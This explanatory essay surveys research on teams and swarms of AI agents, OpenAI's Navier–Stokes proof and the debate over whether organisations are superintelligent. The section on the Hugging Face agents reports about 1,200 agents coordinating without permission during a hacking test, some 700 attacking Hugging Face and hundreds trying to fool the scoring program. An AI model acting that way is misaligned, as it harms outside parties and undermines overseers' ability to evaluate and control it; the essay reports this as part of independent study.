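| Speeding up a calculation on a chip | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Speeding up text generation on a chip | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

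On the proof and the chip calculation, the average team of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents, which is a strong result by the any-of-n yardstick. The proof score, however, counts the gaps an agent has filled, and forum posts were long enough to hold whole solutions, so a team could combine proofs by different members. The best of 100 counts only what one agent filled, and combining the work of all 100 might have raised their score a lot. The chip score depends on the speed of a single program, so the team must have found a faster program than any of the 100 agents did.

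Agents mostly used the forum to report what they had tried and what it scored. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Sharing helped least when almost every attempt failed, as in the text-generation task, or when separate agents already scored close to the best any method reached.

The teams' advantage also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led at every budget on only three of them. Separate agents did slightly better than teams on the proof, which had been the teams' greatest success with the weaker model.

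### A game that no agent finished alone

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of reach. The study used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 games of six to ten levels each, either separately or in teams of three or five that shared a log of findings.

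No agent working alone finished the game LP85 in 64 attempts, while teams of five finished it in 13 of 20. A lone agent's true success rate could still be up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would finish only 21% of the time. Across all games, teams of five used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but doubling the number of separate agents to ten would raise that 21% to only 37%. One agent with five times the usual number of moves did no better than 10% at any level.

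The structure of the games helps explain this. Suppose a game has eight levels and an agent has an even chance of solving each one. An agent working alone finishes the game 0.4% of the time, and at least one of five separate agents finishes 1.9% of the time. If the five agents share every solution, each level has to be solved by only one of them, and the team finishes 78% of the time.

This only works if agents can tell which findings are right. Clearing a level proves that a solution works. On a set of command-line tasks without such clear feedback, teams of two did no better than two separate attempts. Agents also need enough time to explore. When five agents had to share the moves normally given to one, the team never got past the first level of LP85.

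LP85 was by far the most favourable of the 25 games. Teams of five only ever finished four of the games, and on seven they got less far on average than the best of five separate agents. Over the whole set, teams finished 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Reaching 8.0% with separate agents would take about 33 of them and nearly five times the team's tokens. Park and colleagues also note that the benchmark is easy for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. A single copy of a better model can therefore soon do what took a team using an older one.

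Teams made progress on open-ended problems too. In one, agents had three hours to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5% of the area on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 separate agents and 89.4% for the best earlier result. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing pieces where they touch as many others as possible, but its version was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made it fast enough for a more thorough search. A third extended it to count contact with the walls.

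This is much like the relay in Hong and Page's model, in which each solver improves an answer that another could not improve further. However, these scores come from the best run of each kind, not a typical one.

### Ten teams of ten or one team of a hundred

Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested such large teams. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

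They explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ*a*(N),

where *a*(N) is the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, on average. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

On the network task, separate agents have a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten have a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. The measured best scores were 81.5 for separate agents and 95.1 for teams. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it would have to average more than 92 to match ten teams of ten. This method of estimating the best score is less reliable where many runs fail or scores cluster just below a ceiling.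 It correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

Large teams may also explore less. Wang and colleagues argue that copying, which spreads good solutions through a small team, makes a large one settle on a single approach. The fully connected teams of data scientists described earlier had the same problem. But the evidence on size is limited, because teams of 64 and 100 had at most two runs per task. Ten isn't always the best size, since both teams of 50 on the network task got the maximum score.

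Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar pattern, with most of the gain coming from going from one agent to ten. Smaller teams catch up with 100 agents if they have more time, so in this case the extra agents make the work faster but don't extend what the team can do.

Big groups can also have trouble agreeing. In an experiment called the Flag Game, groups of more than about 16 AI agents split into camps. In SwarmWorld, an experiment at MIT, 200 agents coordinated through shared objects, a form of stigmergy, which ants also use. Agents that coordinate this way don't all have to read each other's messages, so the method may suit large groups better than a forum does.

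### Dividing up a software project

Software ought to suit teams that divide the work, because a program has many parts. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) tested this on 200 tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its code. They could run the original and read its documentation. A lead agent assigned work to other agents, usually four or five, and combined their results.

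Teams rebuilt programs more accurately than a lone agent, but they cost three to seven times as much. The study did not give a lone agent the same budget, for example by letting it make several attempts, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation. The gains were also larger on easy tasks than on hard ones. If teamwork had let agents do harder tasks, one would expect larger gains on the hard ones, as in the games, where teams had their largest lead in solving a game completely.

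The results depended heavily on which work the lead handed out. Agents that explored the original program before anyone wrote code kept helping as their number rose to 16, while agents that wrote or tested code stopped helping beyond about four. Each explorer could report something new about how the program behaved, whereas more writers produced more files for the lead to fit together. The best division of work depends on the task. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the code's layout in advance, handing out the writing worked best.

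Explorers could also run on a much cheaper model. A team with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and Luna as the explorers got 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. But when Luna agents wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents, reports nearly the opposite. In its swarms, the strongest models plan the work and generally cheaper ones carry it out. The swarms rebuilt the database program SQLite to similar quality with every mix of models. Cursor's planners may have split the job into pieces simple enough for weak models, but the report is a company's account of its own product and covers only one program.

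A manager can also hold a team back. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned the work and collected the reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than teams without a manager and worse than agents working separately, because workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn from each other. This is compatible with the coding results, since a managed team can do better than one agent but worse than ten agents without a manager.

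### Speed-ups and the exponent λ

OpenAI says "ultra", the highest setting of GPT-5.6, coordinates several agents to finish complex tasks faster. But teams in the study by Samway and colleagues took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long as a lone agent. The slowest teams were those whose lead stopped work while others were busy.

Teams are more likely to save time when agents can work on separate parts without waiting. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) had agents plan routes for robots sharing a floor. Each agent planned for a few robots while the other routes stayed fixed. A coordinator then checked the proposals and combined those that didn't interfere. The agents also learned which collisions the check had found. Without this feedback, a team of three rarely produced a collision-free plan. On a larger task, six agents typically finished their search about twice as fast as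 one agent that controlled every robot, though they used more computation in total.

One can turn such results into a rough value for λ, the exponent that relates the number of parallel workers to their rate of output. If *n* agents reach the same result as one agent in a fraction of the time, then

λ = log(speed-up) / log(*n*).

For six agents who are twice as fast, λ is about 0.39. If 16 agents were four times as fast, it would be 0.5.

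The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. At those values, six agents would work 2.4 to 3.5 times as fast as one. His estimate is well within the range that seems plausible for human research.

It would be risky to apply such a value to much larger swarms, since the large teams on a shared forum stopped improving altogether.

### Training agents to cooperate

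The models in these teams had instructions for working together but no training in it. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cooperate. Copies of one model work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task, with no leader or roles. Any agent can message one teammate or all of them. Each recipient gets a notification and decides whether to read the message.

Every agent in a team gets the same reward:

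reward = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used),

where S is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875. For each problem, eight teams try separately. Training then makes the model more likely to write what the better teams wrote, including their messages, so an agent can earn a reward by helping a teammate succeed.

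In one task, each of four agents held a private number, and at least one had to return the full list in order. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list. Sending a number helps only the others, so the individually rewarded agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers, and many stopped sending their own. Teams that learned by imitating successful teams succeeded 35% of the time.

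In the other task, agents searched a maze that any of them could solve alone. Jha and colleagues compared the teams with agents trained to work alone, giving both the same training budget and the same number of tokens per agent. With six agents, the teams found the exit about seven percentage points more often than the best of six solo-trained agents. With four, the difference was not statistically reliable. The doors appeared in the same order for everyone, so agents who couldn't communicate tended to search the same branch first, while trained teams divided the branches among themselves. Individual rewards worked about as well here, because a message that helped a teammate often brought help in return. With more agents, separate search also came close to perfect success, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed.

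The trained habits carried over to somewhat larger teams. When agents trained in teams of four worked in teams of eight, they still collected all the numbers more than twenty times as often as those trained by imitation, but every method did poorly with 16 agents. If each number has a 90% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent gets all the others' numbers 73% of the time in a team of four and only 21% in a team of 16.

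These results come from two artificial tasks and very small models, with one training run for each method. The number task, like the hidden profiles, shows only that agents can pool facts.

### Agents that share internal state

All these teams communicated in text, which loses some of what a model has computed. As a language model reads, it computes numbers for each token and stores them in a cache, which it uses as it writes. Agents that share these numbers are the closest thing to a hive mind that researchers have built with language models.

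In 2025, Gleb Rodionov and colleagues described Hogwild! Inference, in which several copies of a model write at the same time and share one cache. Each copy can read the others' text word by word as they write it. Existing models could use the shared cache to coordinate without extra training.

Different models can't use each other's caches directly, because they represent the same text with different numbers. Tianyu Fu and colleagues built Cache-to-Cache, a small trained network that translates one model's cache for another. Pairs of models connected this way were roughly 3% to 5% more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and about twice as fast.

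Jiaru Zou and colleagues built LatentMAS, a system in which agents share intermediate steps of reasoning without putting them into words. Groups of these agents produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens than groups that communicated in text, and ran about four times as fast. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%.

So far the largest benefits are in speed and cost. The tests used short questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so they are weak evidence about projects lasting hours. Copies of the same model can share internal state most easily, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Sharing unfinished thoughts could make those mistakes even more alike, because one copy's error would reach the others before they had reached their own answers.

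## What thousands of AI agents have done together

Developers have put far more agents to work on a single problem than anyone has used in a controlled test. The evidence on these swarms comes from case reports, mostly by the companies that built the agents. None of the reports includes a control group, such as fewer agents doing the same job or agents that couldn't communicate. Companies also have more reason to announce a success than a failure. The reports are therefore fairly good evidence of what a swarm achieved, but poor evidence of how much the agents gained from working together.

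### The Navier–Stokes run

The most impressive case is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite within a finite time, which is called a blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

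On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved that a blowup can happen. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could write to each other, and the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once.

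The researchers made many of the decisions a research director would make. On September 1, they set the agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. The researchers also included some easier problems. One was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours by finding a blowup.

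OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The winning group, which received this kind of guidance, found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version that a computer could check.

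Coordination between the groups resembled a corporation with human managers much more than a leaderless swarm. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how the 10,000 agents divided the work within their group.

### Messages and tokens per agent

While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent across 10,000 agents, and 13 million tokens is roughly as much text as a hundred novels. An agent that ran for the whole 88 hours would have sent a message about every 20 minutes. There were about 48,000 tokens per message, so unless the messages were very long, most of the text was the agents' own work rather than conversation.

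These averages are rough. The totals may include other groups that worked on the same problem, in which case each agent did less. Many agents probably also joined late. If the Euler run took 50 hours, the other agents had at most 38 hours left to use its result.

No agent could have read everything the others wrote. Even at 100 tokens per message, 2.7 million messages come to 270 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context window. One person could read the whole discussion of the first Polymath project in about 12 hours. In a swarm this large, someone or something has to choose what each member sees, and OpenAI's researchers did some of this by carrying ideas between groups.

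According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars. That fits a calculation by the software developer Simon Willison. The agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, though the unreleased model may cost more or less to run. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, of which OpenAI reported solving only the Euler question in the announcement.

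### The standing of the proof

The Clay Institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

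OpenAI published the proof both as a written paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two versions don't match. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires bounds on four more derivatives of a function than the result controls, while the closest Lean version requires five more and uses a different calculation. A second estimate differs in both its form and its proof.

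An example in their paper shows why this matters. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. The Lean proof showed that the statement was true, but not that the original argument was valid.

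Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The agents' answer is therefore very likely right, but the written proof still needs ordinary review by mathematicians.

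OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it, which the prize rules allow. So the result also leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) noted that month, they had yet to release numerical data that the proof depends on, so nobody else could fully check it.

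### The dispute over priority

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also on the other side of a dispute about OpenAI's proof. They had been working with Anthropic's models on an approach developed by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that on August 15 they used this approach to prove a blowup for the Euler equations. Their proof included an outside force, which OpenAI's later proof did not. They released their results hours before OpenAI's announcement.

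OpenAI says it began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. Buckmaster raised the possibility that OpenAI had made use of the pair's work, such as the drafts they stored in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before its release. In the announcement, it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training. No outside investigator has published a finding on this.

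The dispute affects how much to credit to the swarm. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour gave the researchers a reason to think such problems were within reach, and so to spend millions of dollars on them. If the model had also picked up part of the method from other people's work, the agents would have had less to discover themselves.

### How much the swarm contributed

Noam Brown, who has publicly represented OpenAI's work on groups of agents, credits the underlying model far more than the swarm. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, as quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. Brown also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

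Brown works on multi-agent systems himself, so he had little personal reason to understate their value, although OpenAI also benefits when people are impressed by its model. The Euler run fits his view. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would be 880,000. The smaller group used less than 1% as much labour to solve a problem that had also been open for a long time, though OpenAI considered it easier.

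His figure of 10% is hard to interpret, however. Suppose an older model would have failed even with 10,000 agents, and the new model would have failed with only one. Both the new model and the swarm would then have been necessary, with no obvious way to split the credit.

The table compares how long different arrangements would take to use 880,000 agent-hours. That is the most the winning group could have used if it never had many more than 10,000 agents.

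| Arrangement | Time needed | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents that cannot communicate | 88 hours | Whether the messages helped |
| 100 separate groups of 100 | 88 hours | Whether one large group beats many small ones |
| 10,000 communicating agents with an older model | 88 hours | How much the new model mattered |
| 1,000 communicating agents | 37 days | Whether the other 9,000 did more than save time |
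| One agent | 100 years | Whether the model needed a group at all |

The first is the any-of-n test. If 10,000 silent agents repeatedly failed to find a proof while communicating groups found one, the messages must have supplied something that extra attempts could not. If the silent agents also found a proof, the result would mainly show that many attempts help. Controlled tests on smaller teams found most of the benefit in the first ten agents, so 1,000 agents might well succeed in the fourth arrangement.

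One run of each kind wouldn't be enough. If groups of 10,000 succeeded 80% of the time and groups of 1,000 succeeded 50% of the time, there would be a 40% chance that both succeeded on their only try, which would make the smaller group look just as good. Ten runs at $6.5 million each would cost $65 million. The researchers would also have to choose a new problem or keep the published proof away from the agents.

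Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that a single copy of the model would have found the proof eventually. At the pace of the agents in the run, one copy would need about a century to write as much as the group did. On that reading, the swarm contributed speed, but enough of it to decide whether anybody gets the answer in their lifetime. A single agent might need far fewer tokens, though, since it wouldn't duplicate other agents' work.

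### How the Hugging Face agents organised themselves

OpenAI's researchers directed the Navier–Stokes groups, but in July 2026 many of the company's agents organised themselves without permission during a test of hacking skills in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The best account of their organisation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

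One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. The coordinator complained that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. The agents developed signals for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but they didn't always coordinate well and sometimes came into conflict.

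METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results so that the others could learn from them. A lone agent that ruined its results could not carry on. But METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never achieved their main goal of finding a general way to fool the test's scoring program.

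Much of their effort also rested on a shared mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers that the scoring program would accept, but they didn't use it because they believed the program would also check how they had obtained the answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included. One would expect such correlated errors from similar models that read each other's messages.

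### Procedure and output

Signals such as "stop" save work when they prevent two agents from interfering with each other, but they also make agents wait. A group can end up spending its effort on the rules themselves, as seems to have happened to a colony of 50 AI agents in the building game Minecraft.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful and claims that AI can learn to organise work. Some evidence supports him. Brown says that incoming messages distracted earlier models, which OpenAI had trained to think alone. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other, and Understanding AI reports that these agents create their own structures to suit the task. The small teams that learned to share private numbers also improved greatly with training.

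It's less clear that agents organise work as well as a person with a simple plan does. In tests by He and colleagues, agents did worse when they negotiated their own arrangement than when the researchers assigned one. A good test of Mollick's claim would be to give trained agents an unfamiliar kind of project and compare their own arrangement with one designed by an experienced manager, with each using the same number of tokens.

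Such a test would have to measure results, because agents can produce a lot of text without getting much more done. Citing figures from OpenAI's own research, Ramez Naam reports that token use per researcher rose 124-fold at the company, while the number of experiments grew by a factor of only 1.6. That is about 78 times as many tokens for each experiment. Treating tokens as workers would give an exponent λ of only about 0.1, far below the usual estimates for human research.

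That reading would be too harsh, because experiments also need chips. Suppose running an experiment takes up 62% of its total time, and agents can speed up only the preparation. By Amdahl's law, preparing experiments 124 times as fast would then increase their number by a factor of just 1.6. Researchers may also have given agents work they used to do themselves, which adds tokens without adding experiments. Experiments also differ in value, so a lab that chose them better could learn much more from a slightly larger number.

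## Whether an organisation can be a superintelligence

A company that directs thousands of AI agents is still an organisation, and some writers think that large organisations had more than human intelligence long before they had any AI. Sebastian Benthall set out this view in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

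1. Organisations outperform individual people on many cognitive tasks.
2. They pursue goals.
3. They work to improve their own abilities.
4. So some organisations are already superintelligent, or could become so.

Kuipers (2012) defends part of this in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, arguing that corporations are artificial agents that solve problems and pursue goals. AI Impacts is more cautious and leaves open whether any human organisation has the features that some researchers expect to set off an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in intelligence).

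### Where organisations outperform people

In most of the studies that AI Impacts collected, groups did better than individuals. In a 1938 study, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study, groups of two and groups of four both beat individuals at problems like those in twenty questions, but the groups of four did no better than the groups of two. All these groups were small, so we can learn little from them about a firm with 100,000 employees.

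Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, writes on Arbital that corporations are strongly superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. At other work, they range from below human level to the level of a very able person. He thinks business strategy is mostly the second kind of work, and that corporations are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

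Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a rocket company to explain the difference. Specialists in engines, aerodynamics, structures and avionics can together design a better rocket than any one engineer could. The company has a wider range of skills than any person, but in each skill it is only as good as its best specialist.

The job of thinking of a clever strategy is much harder to divide up. Miles models this as a team in which everybody suggests an idea and the team keeps the best one. Suppose the quality of ideas is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 100 independent ideas averages about 150, the best of 1,000 about 165, and the best of seven billion only about 228.

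The team also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake, but it turned out to be crucial. Miles argues that a company of Go players would have rejected that move even if somebody had suggested it.

This limit matters less when an organisation can test ideas. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Miles's model also leaves out people improving each other's ideas, as Krush and Khalifman did in the game against Kasparov. A team that works on a strategy for months could therefore do better than the model suggests, though Yudkowsky is probably right that companies often don't.

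### The versatility objection

Benthall quotes an objection by Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the early 2010s. Muehlhauser reserves the term "superhuman intelligence" for agents at least as good as humans at almost every skill. An organisation may be better than most people at digging oil wells, but it isn't usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems. Its members' brains are also limited to the size of a skull, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

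Benthall replies that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require, so an oil company's lack of musical talent doesn't count against it. He also counts an organisation's computers as part of it, which means some organisations already do part of their thinking in data centres.

The first of these replies is too broad, because it would also apply to a chess program whose only goal is to win at chess. The program has every skill it needs, but hardly anyone would call it superintelligent. A better reply is that organisations can hire people with the skills they lack. An oil company that wanted a symphony could employ a composer, and a large university already employs leading experts in dozens of fields. A big enough organisation might therefore come close to passing Muehlhauser's test, which only requires it to match humans.

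Hiring can make an organisation very versatile, but it adds little beyond that. A composer it hires still writes music only as well as one good composer does, and training the staff has a similar limit. So the organisation may still do no better than the best individuals at work that can't be divided among people.

### Whose goals does a company pursue?

Benthall points out that economists routinely treat organisations as having preferences. Kuipers relies on a leading AI textbook, which defines an intelligent agent by how it chooses actions to achieve its goals. This definition is easy to meet, since the same textbook uses a simple robot vacuum cleaner as an example of an agent.

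Philosophers disagree about whether such goals really belong to the organisation. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent needs a representation of how things are, a representation of how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) classes this as a realist account, on which a suitably organised firm, court or state literally is an agent. The discursive dilemma gives this view some support, because a court that wants consistent rulings may have to adopt a verdict that most of its judges reject. Opponents think a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. They hold that only the people in a company want anything, though it may be convenient, especially in law, to treat the company as if it did too.

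A firm's performance depends more on whether its members work towards the same goal than on who is right about this. Yudkowsky notes that executives may turn down a profitable plan because they fear being held personally liable. If a company assassinated a rival's chief executive, the people who had taken the greatest legal risks wouldn't receive all of the benefit. So companies pursue goals, but not single-mindedly enough to support the argument's conclusion that they will do whatever makes them more intelligent.

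An anonymous commenter on the AI Impacts survey proposes a stricter test, instrumental efficiency. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses. When a strong chess program makes a surprising move, even a grandmaster should assume the move is good. Companies clearly fail this test. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had noticed the mistakes long before the board acted. The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

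The test shows how far companies are from perfect judgement, but it seems too strict as a definition, because a system can be far better than people at something and still make mistakes that people can see. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. The Go program could still beat almost any human in an ordinary game.

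### Can organisations improve themselves?

Benthall's evidence that organisations improve themselves is that they raise money, hire analysts, buy computers and fund AI research. *SRG 4*, another part of the online reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists older changes that made organisations smarter, including writing, printing, money and new ways of running a business. These improvements were huge, but they spread over centuries and no single organisation made them all.

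Yudkowsky thinks corporations show little interest in improving how they think. Very few let their employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers. A company also can't redesign its most important parts, human brains. When it tries to improve its procedures, it may only add bureaucracy.

The trial of management practices near Mumbai fits both views. Advice raised productivity by 17% in a year, so organisations can improve. If a firm could repeat that every year, it would be almost five times as productive after a decade. But the plants in the trial needed outside consultants to get started and later dropped about half of the new practices. Improvement would reinforce itself only if the gains lasted and made further gains easier to find.

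Some commenters on Benthall's post object that organisations suffer from diminishing returns as they grow. Another commenter answers that organisations rule the world anyway. Diminishing returns don't stop an organisation from becoming very powerful, but they make it harder for growth alone to cause an intelligence explosion.

Better tools might overcome these limits. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one reader argues that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit on its intelligence. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Miles avoids this question by assuming that corporations don't use AI.

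Whether an organisation found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof depends on whether OpenAI's agents count as part of the company. Noam Brown, however, gave the underlying model most of the credit. If owning a superintelligent machine were enough to make a company superintelligent, an organisation could be a superintelligence as soon as such a machine existed, but this would have little to do with people working together.

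### Bostrom's change of definition

Nick Bostrom used to exclude organisations from his definition of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly every field, including creative science, wisdom and dealing with others. He allowed that a network of computers could qualify, but excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. If it appointed someone to speak for it, you would be talking to only one scientist.

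In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom no longer required a single intellect. His category of collective superintelligence covers systems of many smaller intellects, so today's organisations differ from it only in degree. His baseline is the early 21st century, and he remarks that present-day humanity might seem close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended over 11,000 years ago.

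A threshold that changes over time is awkward if superintelligence is supposed to be the level at which something new happens, because the same system might qualify today but not in 2100. A changing threshold makes more sense if what matters is how far a system is ahead of everyone else at the time.

| Definition | Would a large organisation without AI qualify today? |
|---|---|
| Muehlhauser: at least as good as humans at just about every skill | Perhaps, if it hired widely enough |
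| Bostrom in 1998: an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | No. It isn't a single intellect, and in many fields it does no better than its best member |
| Bostrom in 2014: a system of many intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many general domains | No. It is one of the current systems |
| The AI Impacts comment: no human can see a better way to achieve its goals | No. Investors and employees often can |

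### Loose and tight integration

Bostrom illustrates a loosely integrated collective superintelligence with an imaginary planet called MegaEarth, which has our communications technology but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as brilliant as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people, based on Earth's 2014 population of seven billion. He expects science there to advance very quickly.

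Phil Goetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, doubts that numbers help this much. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton. There may be a thousand times as many trained composers today as there were in Mozart's time, but we don't have a thousand Mozarts. By Goetz's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. He blames organisation, because scientists can't absorb or even notice most of each other's work.

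His count probably exaggerates the problem, because lists of great advances tend to include only a few from each period, no matter how much people discover. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, says that the first experiments were fairly simple, but a few years later researchers had to stack several delicate layers without letting them touch in the wrong places. So part of the fall comes from problems getting harder. But if attention is even part of the limit, most of the work by MegaEarth's geniuses would go unread.

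Bostrom suggests that a collective could eventually become so tightly integrated that it forms one large mind. In a passage reproduced by organism.earth, he asks whether the internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". Yudkowsky expects some problems to need one big brain with fast internal connections, which a company can't build by hiring more people who talk to each other.

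Humans have little prospect of becoming this integrated. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, whereas two people are linked by little more than speech. Bostrom also considers it infeasible to download thoughts from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. He expects human organisations to improve in more ordinary ways, such as through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucracy and better ways to combine information.

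Digital minds could go further than companies, since some kinds could share memories and copies could have the same goals. That would remove some of the conflicts that hold companies back. So far, though, sharing internal state has mainly made AI agents faster and cheaper to run, and nobody has shown that these agents form a mind with much greater abilities.

### Intelligence as social throughout

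Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that it's a mistake to start from a single mind because human intelligence is already collective. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, language let people pass on knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing and law stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, so they consider the system functionally more intelligent than the scribe. They expect more powerful AI to come from richer societies of humans and AI agents, growing "like a city", rather than from one huge mind.

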